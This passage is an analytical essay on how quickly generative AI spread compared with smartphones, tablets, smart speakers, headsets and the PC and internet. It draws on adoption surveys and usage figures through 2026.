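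- Location: both phones have to report where they are, and the iPhone has had GPS since 2008.
- Payment: riders have to leave a card number with the company, so that nobody handles cash in the car.
- Drivers: enough people with a car and a smartphone have to be willing to work for the fares, and the city has to allow it.
- Riders: enough customers have to live close together to keep those drivers busy.

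The location and payment technology for ride-hailing existed by 2008. Uber began taking passengers in San Francisco in 2010, at first with professional drivers, and companies started signing up ordinary people with their own cars in about 2012. Improving the app could not bring in enough drivers and riders, because each group was waiting for the other to join.

A hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, covering 100 square kilometres, shows why the number of users matters. In 2011, 35 percent of the adults have a smartphone, and one in ten of these owners uses a ride-hailing app for one ride a month. That makes about 117 rides a day, or seven an hour over a 16-hour day. If a driver needs two rides an hour to earn a living, the town can support about four drivers at a time. If they are scattered at random, the nearest driver is on average 2.5 kilometres from a rider in a straight line, and further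 if some are busy.

By 2016, 77 percent of the town's adults have a smartphone, and one owner in five uses the app, still for one ride a month. The town now supports about 16 drivers, and the nearest is on average 1.25 kilometres away. Waiting times have halved, although neither the app nor the phone has improved, and the shorter wait will attract more riders. Half of the growth in rides comes from more people owning smartphones. A map app would have worked just as well if only one person in town had a smartphone.

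Ride-hailing started slowly. In October 2014, 11 percent of American smartphone owners used their phone at least occasionally to reserve a taxi or car service, according to *The Smartphone Difference*. Only 4 percent did so frequently, and 72 percent never did. Pew's later surveys found that 15 percent of all adults had used a ride-hailing app by late 2015, and 36 percent by late 2018, eight years after Uber's first rides. The ceiling for adoption is probably well below 100 percent, because drivers in thinly populated areas may never find enough passengers.

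Ride-hailing had little to do with how the smartphone became part of daily life, although people often give it as an example of a platform's most important uses arriving late. Owners were already using their phones throughout the day when nearly three quarters of them had never ordered a car with one. Ride-hailing did arrive late, and few people in 2007 predicted it. It changed the way many people get home from an airport or a bar.

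The pattern is based on only a few uses, and banking does not fit it neatly because it gained from portability but still caught on slowly. The number of other people who had to change their behaviour may better predict how quickly a use caught on than whether the use was new. People could use a map without anyone else's cooperation, and social media could draw on friends who had already joined on a computer. Banking needed every bank to build an app and customers to trust it, while ride-hailing needed a workforce of drivers.

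### Paying by phone

Paying by phone in a shop also depended on the shop having a terminal that could read the phone. Google launched a phone wallet in 2011, and Apple followed with Apple Pay in 2014. More than a decade later, estimates of phone payment use differ widely, largely because they count different things.

| Source | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve data | All payments made with a mobile app | about 5% |
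| PYMNTS | Eligible purchases in shops made with Apple Pay | 10.2% |
| Capital One | Americans who use a digital wallet in shops | 38% |
| Logica | Americans who use a phone or mobile device for purchases in person | 57% |

The Federal Reserve and Capital One figures appear in American Banker's *The rumor of cash's death is greatly exaggerated*, which explains that the Federal Reserve's count is low because it records card payments made through a phone as card payments. The Apple Pay figure comes from a 2025 survey of 3,339 consumers in PYMNTS's *Mobile Wallet Use Jumps 31% as Apple Pay Faces Rising Competition*, and Retail Customer Experience reports the Logica study. The first two rows of the table are about payments, and the last two are about people. Together, they suggest that a large minority of Americans, and perhaps most, sometimes pay by phone in shops, but that phones account for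 a much smaller share of purchases there.

Americans did change how they pay. The share who use no cash in a typical week rose from 24 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2026, according to Hatfield's *From cash to credit, how Americans' payment methods have changed* (2026). Cash fell from about a third of all payments in 2016 to 14 percent in 2025, according to O'Brien and Phelps's *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026). Cards took much of its place. The average consumer made 47 payments a month in 2025, 31 of them by credit or debit card, and some of those presumably through a phone. O'Brien and Phelps conclude that payment behaviour has changed more gradually than payment technology.

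People changed their habits more readily for sending money to friends than for payments they could make by card, most likely because of what Rogers called relative advantage. Paying by card already takes only a few seconds, so using a phone saves very little. Sending money to a friend without a phone or computer was harder because it usually meant cash or a cheque. Christensen and colleagues found that by 2023, half of American households used PayPal, Venmo or a similar service, and 72 percent of those households used it to exchange money with family or friends.

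Adoption of phone payments may now be speeding up. In the PYMNTS survey, the number of people using a mobile wallet in a shop each week more than doubled in a year, though Apple Pay's share of purchases rose only from 8.9 to 10.2 percent.

### Uses that stayed minor

Some smartphone uses attracted few people even though the technology they needed was in place. In the early 2010s, Foursquare and Facebook encouraged people to "check in", or tell friends that they had arrived at a café or an airport. Pew found that 18 percent of smartphone owners used such a service, while 74 percent used the same GPS to get directions or recommendations (Price, 2012, *New Report from Pew Internet Looks at the Use of Location-Based Services*). Unlike a map, a check-in is worth little unless friends see it and care. Foursquare moved check-ins to a separate app in 2014.

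In late 2014, 25 percent of American smartphone owners used their phones at least occasionally to look up bus or train information, and 10 percent did so frequently. Where people lived limited this use, since most Americans rarely take public transport.

Video calling shows that slow early adoption can be mistaken for a lasting lack of interest. It had disappointed European carriers in the 2000s, and in 2011, a year after Apple built its FaceTime video service into the iPhone, only 13 percent of smartphone owners, and 25 percent of those under 30, had made a video call on their phones. Phones had been capable of video calls for years when the pandemic of 2020 created a need for them. Many people could not meet in person, and video calls became familiar to most families and offices.

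### Complaints about habitual use

Owners began to complain about their phones as using them became a habit. In the 2014 study, 79 percent of owners said at least once during the week that their phone had made them feel productive, but 57 percent said it had made them feel distracted. Among owners under 30, who used their phones most widely, 73 percent reported feeling distracted, compared with 32 percent of those aged 50 and over.

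By 2026, 53 percent of American adults thought they spent too much time on their smartphone, and 41 percent said it hurt their sleep, according to Pew Research Center. Forty-five percent had tried to cut back in the previous year, but only a quarter of those said they were very or extremely successful. Pew also found that three quarters of adults supported banning phones during school lessons.

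## 2010 to 2026: tablets, watches, headsets and smart speakers

People choose the smartphone as a precedent for AI because it succeeded. While it was becoming part of daily life, companies also launched tablets, smartwatches, virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and smart speakers, and each had backers who expected it to become the next mass platform.

### The selection problem

The success bias that Lilien and colleagues found in sales forecasts also affects arguments about platforms. The smartphone shows that a successful technology can start slowly, but whether AI is likely to follow the same path depends on how often slow starters succeed. Estimating that rate requires counting the ones that failed as well.

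As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 new platforms become universal, and that 80 percent of those start slowly, as do 90 percent of the rest. Then 16 platforms would start slowly and succeed, and 72 would start slowly and fail. A slow starter's chance of success would be 16 in 88, or about 18 percent, slightly below the 20 percent for all platforms. If successes and failures were equally likely to start slowly, a slow start would not be evidence either way.

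The five devices below show what else can happen to a platform that people expect to follow the smartphone's path. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often new platforms succeed. A list that included wireless earphones or 3D television would give a different success rate.

### Tablets and watches

Apple's iPad went on sale in April 2010. Two months later Steve Jobs compared personal computers to trucks, saying they would still exist but fewer people would need them. In 2013 the research firm IDC forecast that tablets would outsell PCs by 2015.

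Tablets at first spread faster than smartphones had. In Pew's surveys, 42 percent of American adults had a tablet by January 2014, less than four years after the iPad's launch. Smartphones had reached only 35 percent about as long after the first iPhone, so an analyst comparing the two devices at year four would have had good reason to favor the tablet. But tablet ownership then levelled off, at 51 percent in late 2016 and 53 percent in early 2021. Worldwide sales peaked in 2014 without overtaking those of PCs.

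People used tablets mainly to watch video, read and play games. Larger phones took over some of these uses, and laptops remained better for typing. Keith (2026), in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, advertises up to 20 hours of reading on one charge and built-in video, audiobooks and music. An advertisement is weak evidence of what owners do, but these selling points are modest for a device that was supposed to replace most computers.

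Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called the company's watch the next chapter in its story when Apple announced it in September 2014. Developers at first treated the watch as a small phone and made apps for shopping and maps. By spring 2017 Amazon, eBay and Google Maps had withdrawn their watch apps, though Google Maps later returned. People kept using the watch to count steps, record exercise, monitor their health and see messages from their phones. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 37 percent had a smartwatch. Many owners probably use theirs every day, since a watch counts steps whenever someone wears it, but only for a few things.

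### Headsets and glasses

Backers of virtual reality openly compared it to the smartphone. When Facebook agreed to buy the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014, Mark Zuckerberg described mobile as the platform of today and predicted that billions of people would one day use immersive technology in daily life. In a February 2016 interview, he said smartphones had taken ten years to reach about a billion units, counting from the BlackBerry of 2003, and that he couldn't imagine virtual reality getting there much faster.

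Those ten years have now passed. Meta, formerly Facebook, had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets by early 2023, according to an internal presentation reported by The Verge. Even if Americans had bought every one, fewer than one adult in twelve would have had a Quest. The executive who gave the presentation also told staff that recent buyers were less keen than early ones, a decline not seen among late smartphone buyers. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. Some people still use headsets for games and exercise.

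Google began selling Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, to selected customers in 2013 for $1,500. Google co-founder Sergey Brin presented it as a way to get information without looking down at a phone. Many people disliked that a wearer might be filming them, and Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015. It sold a version for workplaces until 2023.

Smart glasses have since made a partial recovery. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica sell glasses that look ordinary but can take pictures, play sound and answer questions through an AI assistant. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, more than triple the previous year's sales. Even if every pair had gone to a different American adult, under 3 percent of American adults would have bought one that year. Still, people who judged smart glasses a failure in 2015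 may have done so too early, as happened with video calls before the pandemic.

### Smart speakers

Amazon's Echo, launched in 2014, is the closest of these devices to a chatbot. It is a speaker that listens for the name Alexa and then tries to answer or carry out whatever the owner says next. Owners had no menu and could ask for anything. Other companies could add "skills", the equivalent of apps, which let owners order a pizza or call an Uber by voice. By 2019 there were more than 100,000 skills, and Google and Apple were selling their own speakers.

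In October 2018, the technology site Stark Insider (2018) reported a prediction that half of American households could have a smart speaker by the end of the year. Voicebot's *Smart Speaker Consumer Adoption Report* (2019) found much lower ownership in January 2019, with 66.4 million adult owners, about 26 percent of adults. This was 40 percent more than a year before, and Voicebot placed speakers on Rogers's curve, with the late majority and the laggards yet to adopt them.

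By February 2026, 35 percent of American adults had a smart speaker, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Ownership grew by about seven percentage points in 2018 alone but by only about nine over the next seven years, though the two surveys may not be strictly comparable. If ownership levels off near 35 percent, about three quarters of eventual owners already had a speaker when Voicebot drew its curve, and the late majority was already buying.

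For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users. Many of the non-users saw no use for the devices or did not trust the companies that made them.

### What owners asked for

Smart speakers record every command, so researchers can study what people do with them as well as what they remember doing. Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan, with colleagues at Mozilla and Yahoo, collected these records from 170 people and interviewed another 19. Mozilla summarised the results.

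| | Amazon Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|
| Users who gave their logs | 82 | 88 |
| Period | May 2015 to August 2017 | September 2016 to July 2017 |
| Average span of a user's log | 210 days | 110 days |
| Commands | 193,665 | 65,499 |
| Average commands on days of use | 18.2 | 23.2 (median 10.0) |
| Most common kind of command | Music | Search |
| Share of commands that controlled lights and other devices | about 17% | about 10% |
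| Entries the speaker misunderstood or overheard | 11% | 17% |

Music, search and control of household devices were the three most common kinds of command on both speakers. The searches were mostly simple, such as converting a measurement while cooking or finding out who sang a song. Timer commands were less common.

Alexa users probably used their speakers on roughly three days in five, since they gave about 11 commands per day over the whole period their logs covered and 18.2 per day of use. The same calculation for Google Home gives fewer than one day in three. Both estimates assume that the published averages weight every day of use equally. Typical owners may have used their speakers less, because the participants were early buyers who volunteered their logs.

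Over the months, Google Home owners tried new ways of phrasing their requests, and their commands grew longer in some areas, but they seldom explored new topics. An open-ended device like this may discourage exploration because, unlike an iPhone with its row of icons, it doesn't show what it can do. In National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019), 69 percent of owners agreed that they didn't know enough about their speaker to use all its features.

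The same survey found that 77 percent of owners used their speaker to play music. In a typical week, 74 percent used it while doing household chores and 66 percent while cooking. The speaker had a clear advantage over the phone when people's hands were busy, but a much smaller one at other times.

Dashbot (2019), a company that analysed chatbots and voice apps, found that timers and reminders were among owners' most common uses, along with music, weather and general information. This is compatible with the logs because they count commands rather than people, and an evening of music may take a dozen commands where a timer takes one. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of owners who shopped by voice fell from 30 to 18 percent, and the share who played games or used other entertainment fell from 26 to less than 17 percent. The share who used home automation rose from 23 to more than 33 percent.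 Some owners had probably tried shopping and games out of curiosity and stopped, although new buyers who never tried them would also have lowered the shares.

### Amazon's losses

Amazon sold most Echo speakers at cost and planned to make money when customers used them, according to a 2022 Ars Technica article reposted on Slashdot as *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure,' On Pace To Lose $10 Billion*. The plan depended on people shopping through the speakers. By Alexa's fourth year, people were speaking to it a billion times a week, but mostly to play music or ask about the weather. Few wanted to buy something without seeing a picture or reading reviews.

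In November 2022, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's devices division was losing more than $5 billion a year. The division was about to bear the largest share of roughly 10,000 job cuts. The Journal later put the total loss from 2017 to 2021 at more than $25 billion, according to Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*. That figure covers Kindle e-readers and other devices as well as Alexa. One former senior employee recalled the worry that "we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer".

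The losses show that Amazon misjudged what people would pay for through a speaker, but owners may still have been satisfied. Someone who bought a cheap speaker and played music on it every evening got good value. Playing music was an established use, even though it earned Amazon little.

### Whether generative AI changed how people use Alexa

In March 2025 Amazon began a trial of Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Alexa+ can hold a conversation, remember earlier ones, and book a restaurant or a repair. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026, free for Prime subscribers and $19.99 a month for others.

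Nine months into the trial, Amazon reported that people were having twice as many conversations with Alexa as before, making three times as many purchases and asking for five times as many recipes. An Amazon interviewee told Modern Retail (2026) that use was still growing every week, whereas it would normally level off once the novelty faded. Amazon (2026) said that by October 2026 hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more.

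All of these figures come from Amazon, and none gives the share of people who use Alexa every day. Someone who used to give Alexa ten commands a week, spread over three days, could now exchange twenty remarks with it on the same three days. Their use would double without becoming more regular. Three times as many purchases may still be very few. The "hundreds of millions" must include more than American speaker owners, who number fewer than 100 million adults. Amazon also gives the Alexa name to the shopping assistant on its website and app, which more than 350 million people had used in the previous 12 months, according to Retail Dive (2026).

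Habits seem to have changed less than the totals suggest. When Amazon opened Alexa+ to the public, it said that customers still relied on Alexa as they always had, while also using it in new ways (Amazon, 2026). BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026) reports complaints about factual errors, delays and long-winded answers. Most likely, a better assistant got existing owners to talk to it more and try more things. It is harder to tell whether they will keep doing the new things, because the trial participants had asked to join and the public version is less than a year old.

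### What the other devices imply for AI

| Device | Reach | Uses that lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 91% of US adults (2026) | Messages, the web, social media, maps and many others | Universal |
| Tablet | 53% of US adults (2021) | Video, reading, games | Common but narrow |
| Smartwatch | 37% of US adults (2026) | Exercise, health, notifications | Common but narrow |
| Smart speaker | 35% of US adults (2026) | Music, simple questions, timers, lights | Common but narrow |
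| Virtual-reality headset | Nearly 20 million Quests sold worldwide (early 2023) | Games, exercise | Niche |
| Camera glasses | More than 7 million sold worldwide in 2025 | Photographs, sound | Niche, growing |
| Google Glass | Small public trial | Some workplace uses until 2023 | Abandoned |

These devices weaken the argument that AI will become universal because the smartphone also took years. Tablets started faster than the smartphone but stopped at about half of adults, and headsets have had the ten years that Zuckerberg asked for. Time alone did not make any of these devices universal. Smartphone use rose once companies supplied what was missing, such as a good touchscreen and cheap data. Anyone who expects the same of AI needs to explain what it still lacks and why that is likely to arrive.

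The failures are also imperfect precedents for chatbots. Most of these devices competed with a phone that already did much of what they offered, and their buyers had to pay for new hardware. A chatbot runs on the phone, is often free, and can answer far more of people's questions than Alexa could in 2017.

Defenders of the comparison can also reply that AI has already overtaken most of these products. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, a larger share than had a smartwatch or a smart speaker after those products had been on sale for a decade. It is therefore hard to argue that AI will end up like the headset, which most people never bought. But a free chatbot is easy to try, and the tablet also reached half of adults even though most people don't use one every day.

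## 2022 to 2025: whether AI spread faster than earlier platforms

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. Anyone who made an account could type a request and get a written answer within seconds. OpenAI had been selling developers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, but few people outside the industry had used it.

### The claim of 100 million users

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Fortune (2023). In early February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that no consumer application had ever grown so fast. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, according to *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023).

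UBS's number did not come from OpenAI. It relied on Similarweb, which estimates website traffic and put ChatGPT at about 13 million visitors a day in January. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that Similarweb's estimates draw on data from browser extensions. He put more trust in a press report citing two people who knew the figures, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. The two daily estimates differ by a factor of about three, though either would be remarkable for a product two months old.

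ChatGPT's early growth was not a record. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced the claim that it was to a UBS analyst who had said only that he could not recall a faster start. The phone game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million monthly users. Downloads are easier to accumulate than monthly users, but Korzekwa thought Pokémon GO was clearly faster. He still considered ChatGPT an outlier, especially because he found no press coverage of it before its launch.

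In March 2023 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a developer conference, "We are at the iPhone moment of AI." Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. He was right that a new product had made an existing technology popular, but four months after the product's launch, no one could yet know whether it had made AI attractive to most people. The same was true of the iPhone four months after its launch, when Apple had sold only a small number.

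### How Bick, Blandin and Deming counted users

Worldwide visitor numbers do not show what share of a population uses AI. The most useful source for that is a series of American surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who designed them to compare AI with the personal computer and the internet (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024).

The economists added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and received 5,014 responses in August 2024 and 5,329 in November. The survey copies the timing and much of the wording of the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment. The survey company Qualtrics recruited respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for payment. The panel is not a random sample, so the economists set quotas for age, education, income and other characteristics,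 and weighted the answers to match the government's figures.

People who take online surveys may like technology more than their neighbours do, and weighting cannot fully correct for this. To check their results, the economists put some of the same questions into another online survey in December 2024. It found that 34 percent of respondents used ChatGPT, compared with 32 percent in their own survey, but both surveys could share the same bias. A Pew survey from February 2024 is a better check because it recruited people by post and included some without internet access. It found that 23 percent of adults had used ChatGPT, and the economists estimate that the share was about 27 percent among those under 65. Their own figure six months later was 28.5 percent before later adjustments.

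Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those who had heard of it were asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then whether they used it outside their job. The first question is modeled on one from 1984, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" People who said yes also reported how many days they had used AI in the previous week and for how long. Someone who had not used it that week could still count as a user.

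The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reported that 39 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The published version gives 45 percent for late 2024. Most of the difference comes from an adjustment the economists made after an experiment in August 2025. They asked half of their respondents whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it, and asked the other half about use straight away. In the first group, 80 percent said they had heard of it, compared with 88 percent in the second. The economists suspect that some people denied having heard of it to skip the follow-up questions. They reweighted the 2024 answers to correct for this, which raised reported use by five or six percentage points.

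Among people with jobs, 27 percent had used AI for work in the previous week, 10 percent every workday and 17 percent only on some days.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

The economists measured each technology's adoption from the launch of what they considered its first mass-market product. For the PC that was the IBM PC in August 1981, and for AI it was ChatGPT. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the American government opened the network to commercial traffic.

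| | First measurement used | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Year 3 (1984) | People aged 18–64 who used a computer at home or at work | 20% |
| Internet | Year 2 (1997) | People of all ages with access, partly estimated from subscriber numbers | 20% |
| Generative AI | Year 2 (2024) | People aged 18–64 who use it at work or elsewhere | 45% |

The internet figure includes children and retired people, who were less likely to be online, and measures access rather than use. But the estimates agree closely with government surveys of people aged 18 to 64 in the years when both exist, so these differences are unlikely to explain the 25-point gap.

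The gap between AI and the PC is smaller at work. A quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984. In their February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues put AI use at work at 26 percent and concluded that it was spreading as fast as the PC had. After the reweighting, the figures for August and November 2024 became 33 and 31 percent, and in the published paper they describe AI as spreading faster. That conclusion depends heavily on how they corrected for a single survey question.

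Early AI users also resembled early computer users in being younger, better paid and better educated than other workers. But women were more likely than men to use a computer at work in 1984 (30 percent against 22), probably because so many secretaries were women, while men were more likely to use AI at work in August 2024 (32 percent against 23 before the reweighting).

### Growth up to 2026

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. The table gives readings from three of their series: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Use Last Week Outside of Work*.

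| | Q3 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all (ages 18–64) | 45% | 48% | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| Use it for work (employed people aged 18–64) | 33% | 33% | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Used it outside work last week (ages 18–64) | 29% | 34% | 42% | 45% | 48% |

Three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, AI had reached a level of adoption that took the internet about seven years, counting from 1995. PC adoption was still a little below 70 percent after 22 years.

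Other surveys give quite different figures for 2026. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49 percent of all American adults said in February that they used chatbots. Pew includes people over 64, and if about a fifth of them used chatbots, age alone would explain the difference from the economists' 58 percent. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) is harder to reconcile with either figure. It found in May that 65 percent of all adults had used an AI platform in the past week. SSRS tracks use of seven named products, including Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. Naming products may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, or lead them to count an assistant built into another app.

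Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives another widely quoted figure, that generative AI reached 53 percent "population-level adoption" within three years. This most likely refers to Americans of working age, because it is close to the economists' estimate for the third quarter of 2025 and the report makes the same comparison with the PC and the internet. It cannot be a share of the world's population, since the 500 million people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 were about 6 percent of that. The report also ranks the United States 24th among countries, with adoption of 28.3 percent, so the ranking must use a different measure.

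### An estimate from ChatGPT's own numbers

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 paper by the research group Epoch AI, estimated American use without a survey by multiplying the reported number of ChatGPT users worldwide by the American share of visits to the website. For March 2025, 15.7 percent of 160 million daily users came to about 25 million Americans, or 7.4 percent of a population of 340 million. Epoch thought the share of Americans using any AI product on a given day might be about 10 percent.

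By the same method, Epoch estimated that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30 percent about six months later. The second figure is uncertain because Epoch also lists 500 million users worldwide for April 2025, and the American share of those would be only about 23 percent of the US population.

The first figure is well below what the surveys imply. In November 2024, 38 percent of people aged 18 to 64 told Bick and colleagues they had used generative AI in the previous week. About seven in ten AI users in their surveys used ChatGPT, and people of that age make up about 60 percent of the population. Even if no child or older person used ChatGPT, about 16 percent of Americans would have been weekly ChatGPT users. Perhaps people overstate their use in surveys. Epoch's method may also undercount Americans, because it assumes their share of users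 equals their share of website visits, and many people use the phone app instead.

Epoch also compared ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity and the microwave oven. Extending the trend in those technologies to 2022 implies that reaching 10 percent adoption would take eight years, about four times as long as ChatGPT took. But the trend is a weak guide to early adoption, because Epoch fitted it only to technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of households. When Epoch included the others, the time needed to reach 10 percent had not fallen at all.

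### Smartphones and chatbots at the same age

Pew has measured adoption of both smartphones and chatbots, but it has no separate smartphone figures from before 2011. The table counts time from the iPhone's launch in June 2007 and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

| Years since launch | Adults with a smartphone | Adults who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | – | 33% (2024) |
| 3.2 | – | 49% (February 2026) |
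| 3.9 | 35% (May 2011) | – |
| 4.6 | 46% (early 2012) | – |
| 5.5 | just over 50% (January 2013) | – |
| 9.4 | 77% (late 2016) | – |

Chatbots reached about half of American adults roughly two years sooner than smartphones did. The growth in chatbot use between 2024 and 2026 is less certain, because Pew Research Center changed its question from whether people had *ever used* a chatbot to whether they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up would have counted in 2024 but not in 2026, which would make growth look slower than it was. But Pew asked the 2024 question only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The experiment by Bick and colleagues suggests that such a filter lowers reported use, which would make growth look faster.

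### When to start the clock

As with the older platforms, the choice of starting date affects all these comparisons. Epoch considered starting with GPT-3 in 2020 and argued that earlier models were too poor to count.

If the count starts with GPT-3, AI took a little over four years to reach 45 percent adoption instead of two. The internet went from 20 percent in its second year to 60 percent in its seventh, so at a steady pace it would have reached about 38 percent at the same point. AI's lead over the internet therefore shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 7, while the PC remains far behind.

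Other changes to the dates would make AI's spread look faster by comparison. About 14 percent of American adults were already online in mid-1995, so the internet had a head start when the economists began counting. Smartphones also had a head start, because Pew's count for 2011 includes BlackBerrys and other phones that were on sale before the iPhone. Measured from IBM's Simon, smartphones took more than 18 years to reach half of American adults.

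Growth rates measured after adoption was under way do not depend on launch dates. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age Americans who used AI rose by about 10 percentage points a year. The internet gained about 8 points a year as it rose from 20 to 60 percent, and the PC gained less than 3 points a year between 1984 and 2003. By this measure, AI has spread only slightly faster than the internet. Most of its lead comes from its first two years, when the share of working-age adults using it rose from almost zero to nearly half.

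### Phones and broadband were already in place

Not having to buy anything would also have helped adoption most in those first two years. David Deming told The Harvard Gazette, in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that computers and internet access were "base layers" that made AI easy to adopt.

If AI spread faster than the PC because it cost users less, its lead should be smaller at work, where employers paid for the computers in the 1980s. This is a rough test, but the figures fit. About a third of workers used AI on the job after two years, compared with a quarter who used a PC after three. Outside work, where people had to buy their own computer, the gap is much larger. Only about 5 percent of adults used a home computer in 1984, while 36 to 39 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used AI outside their jobs in late 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the 1984 survey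 asked only about use at home, while people can use AI on a phone anywhere. Still, it suggests that low cost explains much of AI's speed.

Workers could also start using AI without waiting for their employers. A Census Bureau survey found that only 5.4 percent of American firms were using AI in February 2024. Six months later, more than a quarter of workers said they used it for their jobs, even by the economists' original, lower count. Many of them presumably worked at firms that had not officially adopted it.

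The well-known chart of ChatGPT's growth in its first two months has a similar weakness. It compares ChatGPT with services that were harder to adopt, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined. Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix required a subscription. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the chart mainly shows how many curious people will try something new when everybody is talking about it.

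Their evidence is that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once those people had tried it, taking about a year to go from 100 million users to about 200 million. Epoch's figures show an even longer pause, with 110 million users in January 2024, though the early estimate counted monthly users and later totals may not have. Growth then picked up, and by Epoch's count ChatGPT had 350 million users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. That later growth is hard to attribute to excitement about the launch.

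More people did take up AI in its first two years than took up the PC in its first two, but this is weaker evidence that AI is more useful than the PC because AI costs little to try.

### Trying AI and using it

The strongest argument that AI did not spread faster than earlier platforms is that adoption figures count people who hardly use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguished the release of a capability from its diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

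Both of Narayanan's figures come from the first version of the paper by Bick and colleagues. The economists calculated the share of hours from how many days people had used AI in the previous week and how long they used it each day. The range is wide because respondents chose from broad bands, such as 15 to 59 minutes. The estimate rose to between 1 and 5 percent in the February 2025 revision and to between 1 and 7 percent in the published paper, partly because the November survey had more detailed bands for heavy users. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the published range equals 24 minutes to 2 hours 48 minutes of a 40-hour week.

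Even the top of that range is small, but a few people account for much of the use. Among people who used AI for work in November 2024, 20 percent spent less than 15 minutes on the days they used it, while 8 percent spent four hours or more. About two thirds of those who used it every workday spent at least an hour a day.

Use outside work was much lighter. The table shows how often people aged 18 to 64 had used AI in the week before the November 2024 survey.

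| | For work (employed people) | Outside work (everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Every day or workday | 9% | 4% |
| Several days | 10% | 14% |
| One day | 8% | 14% |
| Users who had not used it that week | 5% | 7% |
| All users | 31% | 39% |

More than half of the people who used AI outside work had used it on at most one day. In 1984, the median adult who used a home computer did so 2.6 days a week. The typical AI user two years after ChatGPT launched therefore used it less often than the typical home computer user did three years after the IBM PC launched, though AI had many more users. One would expect this if the price of a computer had kept casual users away.

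Hours of use are an imperfect measure of how much a technology matters. Half of all smartphone sessions in one early study lasted less than five seconds, and a worker who gets a useful answer from a chatbot in a minute may have avoided an hour of searching. Bick and colleagues asked people how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Their answers implied savings of 1.4 percent of all work hours, more than the lowest estimate of the time people spent using AI. But people may misjudge how long a task would have taken them.

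People were not losing interest in AI, even though their use was light. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age adults who used AI at all grew by 38 percent, while the share who had used it outside work in the past week grew by 67 percent. Nearly four in ten employed adults now use it at work in a given week, according to the writer Dror Poleg's tracker of the same data. The share of work hours spent using AI has risen more slowly.

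Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as evidence of slow diffusion. OpenAI introduced these models in 2024, and almost a year later fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one from the menu on a given day. Use then rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the kind of model automatically. But that sudden rise also fits the pre-iPhone view that better product design can change habits quickly.

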